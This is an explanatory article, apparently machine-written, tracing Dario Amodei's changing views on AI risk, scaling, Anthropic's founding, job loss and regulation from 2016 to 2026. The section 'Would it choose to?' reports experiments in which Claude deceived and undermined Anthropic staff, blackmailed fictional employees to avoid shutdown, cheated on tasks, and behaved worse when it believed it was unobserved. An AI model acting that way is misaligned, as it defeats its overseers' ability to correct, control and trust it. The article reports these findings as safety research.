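# How Dario Amodei's public views on AI risk and safety changed, 2016 to 2026

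## From machine-learning accidents to the founding of Anthropic, 2016 to 2022

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher who co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and has run it since 2021. He has written and spoken publicly about the risks of AI for ten years, first as a researcher at Google and OpenAI and then as the head of a company that competes with both. His position has changed a good deal. In 2016 he wanted researchers to discuss accidents such as a robot knocking over a vase, and mostly to leave superintelligence out of the discussion. By November 2026 he was asking for laws to slow down the most advanced systems.

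Amodei came to AI from biology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he had hoped to find treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family, and that he switched to AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually lead to treatments faster. APPSO's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times profile, traces his studies from Caltech to Stanford to a doctorate at Princeton. He then worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and moved in 2016 to OpenAI, where he became vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT.

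Much of Amodei's thinking about risk starts from alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train a modern AI system on data and rewards and then examine how it behaves, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Examining it becomes harder once the system is better at its job than they are. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's.

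### The cleaning robot

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out a research agenda on what it called accidents. Amodei signed the paper as a Google Brain researcher, as did Chris Olah and Dan Mané. John Schulman was the only one of the six authors then at OpenAI, where Amodei spent the following four years.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design of a machine-learning system. The designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, but the system does something harmful and unexpected. The paper sorted accidents by where the design went wrong, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

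A robot given the wrong objective may cause negative side effects, such as knocking over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. An objective that covers only one aspect of the world makes the robot indifferent to everything else. There are too many possible breakages to penalise each one. Penalising any change to the robot's surroundings is worse, since the robot would then try to stop other people from changing things. A wrong objective can also lead to reward hacking, where the system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its own vision.

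Sometimes the designer knows the right objective, but it's impractical to check often whether the system is meeting it. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight. For example, the robot should throw away candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. It could ask the office workers who owns an object, but it can't ask about every one.

The last two problems arise even when the objective is correct, because the system still has to learn. Safe exploration means trying things out without doing something disastrous. For example, the robot should be able to experiment with mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions unlike those in training. Habits the robot learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor, and it may still be fully confident in them.

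The paper was deliberately modest. Public discussion of accidents had dwelt on superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, and Amodei and his colleagues thought these scenarios were unnecessary and led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They did not call the scenarios false. They expected the five problems to matter more as systems gained autonomy, and in the conclusion they described the risk of larger accidents as hard to gauge but worth preparing for. They chose questions that researchers could usefully run experiments on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later described the list as a commonly cited taxonomy and tested three of its problems against real cases.

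"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives one line to misuse, meaning harm that people do through AI. The line appears under "Abuse" in a list of related topics, with a footnote about a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system. Amodei later discussed misuse at much greater length.

In his 2026 essay, Amodei cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as evidence that he was working on AI's risks long before Anthropic existed, and it clearly is. He also recalls a "haunting" question from those years, whether to work in the field at all. The paper doesn't mention that question. Amodei and his co-authors expected AI to be overwhelmingly beneficial and asked how to build it well. His memory may still be accurate, since a technical paper with six authors is a poor place for private doubts, but the evidence for this doubt is his own later account.

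### What scaling added

Between 2016 and 2020, Amodei gained a much more specific reason to expect powerful AI. According to 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, he wrote a 26-page internal paper at OpenAI in 2017, called "Big Blob of Compute", in which he argued that machine intelligence is essentially a function of scale, so bigger models are smarter. 龙's piece is a Chinese summary of an Atlantic article for which the journalist Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people.

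Published measurements followed in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of very different sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets.) They then measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Amodei is the last of the ten authors, and the paper credits him with guidance throughout the project. As long as data and training time are not the bottleneck, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N like this:

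$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

The constant N_c cancels out in a comparison of two models. If one model has ten times as many parameters as the other, its loss is 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, times as large, a reduction of about 16%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by 16%, for a total reduction of about 30%. Halving the loss would require roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

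The returns diminished steeply, but Amodei's group cared more that the line showed no sign of bending. Similar power laws held for the amount of training data and for computing power. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. The team went on to train GPT-3, which had over 173 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the paper.

The smooth curve relating scale to ability made distant dangers look near. In 2016 nobody could say what lay between a speech recogniser and a superintelligent agent, so it was fair to call the agent speculative. If ability grows with scale, developers can close that gap by spending more on computing power. Anthropic later wrote that the computing power going into the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. That growth, combined with a curve that has not yet bent, gives a rough schedule for progress. But the curve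 gives little warning of which abilities will appear along the way. Kaplan and colleagues compared it to economic growth, which looks smooth in total but doesn't show which technologies are behind it. Small, steady improvements in prediction could hide sudden new abilities, including dangerous ones.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) measured loss, and noted that whether lower loss meant better performance on tasks people care about still had to be checked. It offered no theory of why the laws held. It also noted that the curves must eventually flatten, since no model can predict language perfectly, and that its own equations contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, an estimate uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. The later "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares with the 2020 results, favoured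 smaller models and more data for the same amount of compute.

In 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei recalled measuring the trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and forecasting that they would continue up to $10 billion. The group may well have believed this, and the forecast has held up well so far, but it does not appear in the published paper. Anthropic also described more uncertainty in 2023, writing that in 2019 logical reasoning, long-term memory and several other abilities still looked like possible "walls" that could stop progress.

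### Leaving OpenAI

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with a group of colleagues, including his sister Daniela, whom Fortune (2025) lists as OpenAI's former vice president of safety and policy. He explained the departure at the Council on Foreign Relations in terms of safety. He said that OpenAI's leaders accepted the scaling hypothesis, but that if the technology was going to be that important, it had to be built properly, and his group did not feel the leaders were taking this seriously. He declined to go into the reasons.

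Dario Amodei was blunter in a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, asking why anyone would argue with a person when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026). Daniela Amodei gave a more positive account, telling the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the founders were running towards something rather than away from something.

The record from the time suggests that Amodei already distrusted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before their two companies became bitter rivals. Tech Brew reports that a New Yorker investigation drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of memos by Amodei and other staff as an accumulation of "alleged deceptions and manipulations" by Altman. In one example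 from Roose's reporting, as 龙 summarises it, Amodei asked Altman for the list of customers approved for the private test of GPT-3, received one, and later said he had found a longer one that Altman had never mentioned. These are one party's notes on a quarrel, so they are weak evidence about Altman, but they are good evidence that Amodei distrusted him before leaving.

The quarrel went back to 2017, when OpenAI was short of money. Roose's sources describe a "Countries Plan", in which OpenAI would auction rights to its future AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to the United States and other major powers. That December Amodei wrote to OpenAI's executives that the plan would worsen an arms race and destroy the organisation's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project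 and had never considered selling AGI to any country. In 2025 Amodei said the group first realised in 2019 and 2020 that these models would have serious national-security implications. If the email is genuine, those dates are too late, because he was already worried about an arms race in 2017.

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Altman's biographer, has written a separate account of the split. According to The Decoder's summary, Hagey found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, and also personal slights, power struggles and a feeling of being overlooked, above all between Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These explanations are compatible, because someone who believes that the danger of AI depends on who builds it has to care whether the builders are honest, and people seldom keep that judgement separate from their grievances. The available accounts don't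 establish how much the grievances mattered.

### The case for one more AI company

Founding another AI company is an odd response to the fear that AI companies will build something dangerous. The closest thing to a written defence from the early years is Anthropic's *Core views*, from March 2023. It appeared two years after the founding and under the company's name, so it is a guide to Amodei's outlook but not an exact statement of it.

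Anthropic argued that safety researchers need access to "frontier" models, the most capable in existence. Some of the worst problems, such as a system that deceives its overseers, may not appear until models come close to human ability. Some safety techniques also work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written set of principles. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need access to them to prove it.

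Nobody knew how hard alignment would be, and Anthropic described three possibilities. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are nearly good enough, and the main risks are larger versions of familiar ones, such as misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. The company expected its work to matter most in this scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, no one can control a system broadly smarter than people, so no one should build one, and Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn others. Anthropic added that a pessimistic world might look just like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that it should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

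In 2016, Amodei and his co-authors had used a cleaning robot as their example and set this scenario aside as too speculative to be useful. It was now one of three scenarios that Anthropic planned around.

The need for access explains why a safety researcher would want a big model, but not how one careful company makes other companies' models safer. In the November 2026 essay, Amodei adds two premises. The first is that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The second, which he calls the race to the top, is that a successful company with careful practices puts pressure on its rivals to copy them. In recruiting, for example, he asks candidates who pick Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned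 down why. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

The essay presents this as the theory that led to Anthropic's founding. The 2023 document never uses the phrase and contains only parts of the theory. Anthropic planned to publish safety research, to make public commitments that outsiders could check, and to show other developers that safer models are also more useful. It did not explain how any of this would change competitors' behaviour. The software designer Andy Matuschak objects in *Anthropic* that the company says nothing about whether other labs would pay attention to its work, or about the enormous incentives to speed up that its founders, funders and employees would face. Amodei may still have held the full theory in 2021.

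Amodei's 2026 version of the founding plan also includes building AI "at the pace needed to get it right", but in 2023 Anthropic did not yet have a programme for slowing the field down. It said it might prefer slower progress but had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for", and it contemplated helping to halt progress only in a near-pessimistic scenario.

Matuschak's point about incentives leads to the obvious objection that a company at the front of a race speeds it up. It spends more, releases more and gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the two companies' rivalry. Amodei acknowledges that leaders speed up the race, writing in the 2026 essay that the race to the top works better for a leader, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".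 He says that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, that it has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record vindicates the strategy overall.

This reply is honest but incomplete, because the dispute is about Anthropic's net effect. Amodei's best example of rivals copying a safety practice is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's 2023 framework of safeguards, which he says other companies followed within months. Such copying can be observed, but nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. In 2025 he called the years since the split almost a "side-by-side experiment", but the two companies have reacted to each other the whole time, which an experimenter would try to prevent.

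The first Claude is the best early test of Amodei's sincerity. Anthropic trained it in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept it for research. Amodei said in 2025 that the company delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to "kick off a race", and that the delay had real commercial costs. In the 2023 document, Anthropic confirmed the training date and the decision to put safety research ahead of public release, but didn't mention a six-month delay or a commercial sacrifice. OpenAI started the race anyway, and Anthropic wrote that it changed course because the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk by early 2023, so releasing Claude would no longer push the frontier forward as much.

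## The dangers he puts first, and how likely he thinks they are

In the summer of 2023, Amodei sorted the dangers of AI by when he expected them. On 10 July he told a Fortune conference that the short-term risks were bias and misinformation, as Oreskovic (2023) reports in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. In the medium term, "in a couple years", models that were good at science, engineering and biology would let people do harm they couldn't otherwise do. In the long term, models would act on the internet or through robots rather than just write text, and might become too autonomous to stop. He put existential risk at the extreme end of the long term and advised people not to "freak out about" it. Later that month he gave a Senate Judiciary subcommittee the same three tiers and singled out biological weapons as the medium-term threat.

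The long-term tier covered the kind of accident described in the 2016 paper, but on a much larger scale. He now expected misuse, which got one line in that paper, to come sooner than accidents. The list left out mass unemployment and governments using AI to seize power, both of which he later wrote about at length.

### The optimistic essay

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on what could go right with AI. It is based on a definition of "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, that he has kept ever since. Powerful AI is a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate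 tasks or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei thought that such a country could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He reckoned that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The same few people often make these discoveries, and often years later than they could have. That suggested to him that talent was the bottleneck, and that powerful AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. But he did not think that intelligence solves everything, because cells take time to grow, data can be missing, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. He was very sceptical of a century's progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

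Within five to ten years of powerful AI, he expected medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease and to cure most mental illness. He thought it possible to cut cancer deaths by 95% and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He was less confident about areas outside medicine. He called 20% annual growth in poor countries a "dream scenario", and he saw no strong reason to think AI would favour peace or democracy.

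Amodei gave reasons for having said little about AI's benefits before. He thought markets would deliver many of them anyway, whereas effort could change the risks. He also didn't want to sound like a propagandist, a prophet or a science-fiction fan. But people had started to take him for a "doomer", and he thought fear alone would not motivate people for long.

This was a change of emphasis. In the essay he called the risks the only thing standing between humanity and a good future, and he expected to keep talking mostly about risks. In spring 2024, according to Ezra Klein's introduction to an interview that year, he was predicting systems so powerful that people like him should not be trusted to decide what to do with them. That year he also wrote two public letters about a California bill on catastrophic AI risks.

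He also kept his optimistic predictions after his warnings grew louder. In 2024 he put the medical results seven to twelve years away, between 2031 and 2036, if powerful AI came early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 essay asking the industry to slow down, he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, which is again between 2031 and 2036.

Amodei did change one belief from the 2024 essay. In a footnote, he expected AI to help build better AI but thought the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine, because other bottlenecks would limit what extra intelligence could achieve. By January 2026 he thought this feedback loop had already started, and that models might be building their successors on their own within one to two years. In September he gave it as the first of his two reasons for slowing down. The footnote was about the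 speed of science, so he didn't flatly contradict himself, but it shows little of his later alarm.

### A new country appears

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), the companion essay on risk, Amodei imagines that a new country of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world around 2027. All of them are more capable than any Nobel laureate and think ten times faster than everyone else. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The country might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might hire its citizens. A government or a company might control it and use it to take over. It might trade peacefully and still put most people out of work. Finally, it might change the world so fast that something unforeseen goes wrong. His examples include risky attempts to enhance human intelligence, addiction to AI companions, and people losing their sense of purpose.

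The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged the essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements. It is consistent with the 2024 essay, which already discussed AI-powered dictatorship and the end of human economic usefulness. It is less consistent with the 2023 list, which included neither danger, and bias was no longer a main category.

Amodei argues that potential terrorists rarely have both the skill and the motive to cause a plague. A person who can make one probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, and such people rarely want to kill at random. The disturbed loner who does want to kill doesn't know how. A model could change this by guiding an untrained person through weeks of laboratory work, much as technical support guides someone through fixing a computer. He writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements showed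 that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He had said "a couple years" two years earlier, so his forecast held up well by his own company's measurements.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his worry about biological attacks is that hardly anyone would carry one out, because the work takes months and the attacker might catch the disease. He agrees enough to doubt that attacks will happen as soon as they become widely possible, but he does not want to rely on every violent person in the world losing patience.

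In January he ranked cyberattacks below biological risks, because they kill fewer people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up, but the cyber risks arrived first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), his main evidence that the danger had become real was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He wrote that biological risks might soon follow and that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind". In 2023 he had placed autonomy risks late in AI's exponential progress.

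### Would it choose to?

Amodei thinks it is fairly clear that a country of geniuses could take over the world if it tried, so he focuses on whether it would try. He rejects two answers to that question.

Amodei rejects the argument that AI models can't turn on people. The argument, which he attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that developers train models to do what people ask, so a model has no more reason to rebel than a robot vacuum cleaner does. Amodei replies that training a model is more like growing something than building it, and that developers keep finding behaviour they never intended. In one experiment, Claude received training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and it then deceived and undermined the company's employees. In another, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down, and other companies' models often did the same. In a third,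 Claude cheated on tasks after being told not to, then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had decided that it was a bad person. Anthropic fixed this last problem by telling the model that cheating was welcome in that setting.

Critics call such experiments entrapment. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used real production environments. This is a good answer for the cheating experiment but a weaker one for the blackmail experiment, where researchers wrote the scenario. That result shows that a model can resort to blackmail, but not how often it would. Good behaviour in tests is also weak evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and when researchers altered a model's internals to make it believe it was not being tested, it behaved worse.

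The other answer is that disaster is inevitable. On this view, developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general and keeps doing so in the real world. Amodei thinks this treats a vague argument as a proof. It assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal with ruthless logic. He says Anthropic's researchers find that models are messier and absorb a range of humanlike characters from human writing, which later training then selects from.

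He is still worried, but for a less specific reason. He thinks that models develop strange behaviours, that some of these behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and that very capable models could do enormous damage as a result. For example, a model might take what it has read about ethics to an extreme and decide to exterminate humanity because of how people treat animals.

But pessimists need not believe that disaster is inevitable. Harlan Stewart, whom Liron Shapira interviews in *what dario amodei misses in the adolescence*, puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 60% to 90%. That estimate falls short of certainty, and it doesn't depend on the single-goal theory. Amodei does deny in passing that misalignment is "even probable, from first principles", but he argues mainly against the claim that it is inevitable, which he associates with a "doomerism" he calls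 quasi-religious. The complaint that he caricatures his opponents is fair on this point. His better argument, that people have a poor record of predicting from theory how trained models will behave, still holds, and it is an equally good reason to distrust a confident estimate of 90% or 5%.

### Who might seize power

Amodei worries more about governments and other large organisations using AI to seize power than about terrorists. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police who will follow orders, and AI could remove that need. He fears drone armies, surveillance of everyone's communications, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI strategists that no human opponent could outwit.

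He ranks the possible culprits, putting the Chinese Communist Party first because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI are second. Amodei wants to arm them against autocracies, but he fears their governments could use the same tools against their own citizens, since so few people would have to cooperate. Undemocratic states that host large datacenters are third, because they could seize the datacenters but could not develop leading models themselves. AI companies are last. He admits this is awkward for him to say, but they have the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, and he thinks their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny.

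He thinks democracies should use AI for defence in every way that doesn't make them more like their autocratic opponents. That rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He doesn't rule out fully autonomous weapons, which a country like Ukraine may need, but he asks for great caution and strong oversight. His main fear about these weapons is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's consent.

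Similar limits were behind Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That argument is close to Amodei's own warning about the power of AI companies. A court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

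He kept to the limits during the dispute. In June he proposed a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, rules giving courts and legislatures oversight of such weapons, and an end to the government's bulk purchases of Americans' data. He still accepted that democracies might need autonomous weapons against a foreign invader.

### Half of entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That period runs to 2030, so it's too early to judge the forecast. In January 2026 he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and complained that some critics had overlooked the time range.

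The standard reply to such forecasts is the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed that when steam engines became more efficient, people burned more coal, because they found more uses for cheaper steam power. The same could happen with labour. If AI takes over 90% of a lawyer's job, the lawyer can spend all day on the remaining 10% and handle ten times as many cases. Every lawyer keeps a job if lower prices lead clients to want ten times as much legal work, but seven in ten lose theirs if clients want only three times as much. When AI does 99% of the job, demand has to grow a hundredfold to keep every lawyer employed, and when AI does all of it, more demand doesn't save any jobs.

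On 5 May 2026, Amodei used the 90% example at an Anthropic event, sitting next to Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. In the Fortune article *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that Amodei was changing the narrative, either because of new evidence or because gloom had become politically damaging. Lichtenberg also reported that Amodei added a caveat almost immediately, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that straining the system this much could cause a "big disruption".

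The example was at least 19 months old. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei had used it to argue that the 10% of the work left to humans would expand to employ almost everyone in the short term, and perhaps for a little while after powerful AI arrived. In January 2026 he applied the same reasoning to farming. Machines took over more and more of the work while farmers grew more productive, until combine harvesters did nearly everything and people moved to factory work.

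But in January he added that he would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following this path. One reason was that people can't retrain as fast as models improve. Another was that AI could take over many kinds of work at once, so a junior lawyer who lost a job to it couldn't easily switch to finance or consulting. AI also seems to overtake less able workers first, and they may then have nowhere to go. And developers find the gaps in a model and train the next one to fill them, often within months, so the leftover 10% keeps shrinking. In the 2026 interview *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, he also told Ross Douthat that he worried about getting people to adapt fast enough to a change that would take only a few years.

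In June, a month after the event with Dimon, Amodei wrote that the pace of AI might overwhelm the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage, the principle that people can still earn something by specialising in whatever they are relatively least bad at. He saw a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss.

Amodei became more worried about jobs between October 2024 and 2025, and he did not retreat from that view in May 2026. In October 2024 he expected the human share of each job to protect workers in the short term, but by 2025 he expected workers to be hurt in the short term. In 2026 he softened how he presented this view. When he discusses jobs in the June essay, he gives no percentage or deadline, and he says that he is not trying to be a "prophet of doom".

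### Odds and dates

Amodei says he hates the term "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, but he has given estimates several times. At the Fortune conference in July 2023, he guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. That October, Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quoted him as giving a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

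| Date | Chance of disaster | Arrival of powerful AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 10% or 20% | | Oreskovic |
| October 2023 | 10% to 25% | | Newcomer |
| Spring 2024 | | In two to five years (2026 to 2029) | Klein |
| October 2024 | No figure | Possibly 2026, possibly much later | Amodei |
| September 2025 | 25% | | Axios |
| January 2026 | "Our odds are good" | Possibly in one to two years (2027 or 2028), very probably within a few | Amodei |
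| June 2026 | No figure | Likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two (2027 or 2028) | Amodei |
| November 2026 | "Very small" with the right choices | | Amodei |

The apparent rise in his odds may not be real, because the 25% he gave in 2025 was already the top of his 2023 range and he worded the bad outcome differently each time. It's also unclear what the bad outcome includes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts his 25% beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% for human extinction, although things can go really badly without everyone dying. His two numbers also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed outcome. They are best read as a rough statement that disaster is a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome.

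Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI slipped by about a year, from 2026 to 2027. In October 2024 he wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that it could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he gave the same wait as before, writing that it could be one to two years away, "as I wrote in Machines of Loving Grace". He also became more confident that it would come soon, going from saying that it could to saying that it was likely if the scaling laws held. Press reports tended to make his forecast sound more certain. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would arrive within a year or two, but Amodei had written of "a decent chance".

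Amodei objects to treating disaster as a matter of fixed odds in his November 2026 essay, but the objection dates back at least to October 2024, when he wrote that the risks "are not predetermined". This doesn't conflict with giving odds, because a forecaster can include a guess about what people will choose to do. But some of the risk depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody can choose. Anthropic's three scenarios from 2023 differed in how hard they assumed it would be. Good choices can make the risk very small only if the problem is solvable in the time available, and Amodei gives no odds on that in his November essay.

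## How fast AI should be built, and what the law should require

The time available depends partly on how fast companies choose to build AI, and Amodei changed his mind about that pace more than about anything else. In January 2026 he thought nobody could slow AI down substantially, but in September he wrote that the industry had to do so. He also changed his views, at different times, on what Anthropic should promise and what the law should require.

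### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, borrowing the idea from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The policy gave each model an AI Safety Level based on what it could do, and each level required certain safeguards. Level 2 covered the models of the time. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic had to protect level 3 models much better against misuse by customers and against theft of their weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy.

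Anthropic promised to test its models regularly as they grew. If a model's abilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle, the company would pause training until the safeguards were sufficient. Because this promise was conditional, Anthropic could make it without supporting a general pause. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, Amodei said that such policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

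In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. But in January 2026 Amodei criticized the company's own rules in a footnote to "The Adolescence of Technology". He wrote that Anthropic had found "over and over again" that it was easy to draw lines that looked important in advance and silly in retrospect. When a technology moves fast, he wrote, it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things".

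The following month Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and relied more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models.

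Amodei's remark about rigid rules only partly explains why Anthropic gave up its promise to stop at a set threshold. A company that sets the threshold in the wrong place can move it and keep the promise. The argument about competitors does explain the decision, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The bigger change was political. Anthropic's policy was supposed to be a prototype for laws that would bind everyone, and by early 2026 Congress had passed no such law.

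### From disclosure to blocking releases

Amodei asked for strong regulation early on. In his July 2023 Senate testimony, he compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes and recommended that new models pass a battery of safety tests, including tests by outsiders, before release.

He was more cautious about a specific bill, California's SB 1047, which legislators debated in 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and let the state sue them. In a July letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The company wanted the state to hold developers responsible for actual catastrophes, and objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It also opposed a new state agency for frontier models. Legislators accepted much of this. In an August letter, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed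 its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

In June 2025 Republicans in Congress were trying to block state AI laws for ten years. Amodei argued in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt when AI was changing so quickly, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban.

Transparency legislation makes AI developers disclose their safety practices, tests and serious incidents, without setting limits on the models. Anthropic supported three such state laws: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. The first two exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 he could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape control, but he did not know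 what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He thought rules written too early might create pointless paperwork and miss the worst risks, while disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules.

In that essay, published in June 2026, he wrote that it was time to go further because Mythos Preview had shown that the risks were "clearly here". He took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model, since aeroplanes are also useful machines that can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. Under Amodei's proposal, every model above a certain amount of training compute would have to undergo testing by a qualified third party for four risks:

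- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated AI research that could accelerate the other three

The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. It could use this power only for the four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report safety incidents promptly. Amodei reserved stricter measures for a time when the best models are more like nuclear materials than aeroplanes.

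The proposal reversed Anthropic's position of 2024, when the company opposed both enforcement before harm and a new agency. Amodei says the measures would have been hard to target then. That fits the SB 1047 letters but not his 2023 testimony, in which he had already asked for tests before release and used the comparison with aeroplanes. He also writes that transparency "felt like all that was possible", which is a political reason rather than a lack of knowledge. In June 2026 he partly returned to his 2023 position, with much better evidence for it.

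That same month, the government used power it already had to take Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restrict OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

### "Fundamentally untenable"

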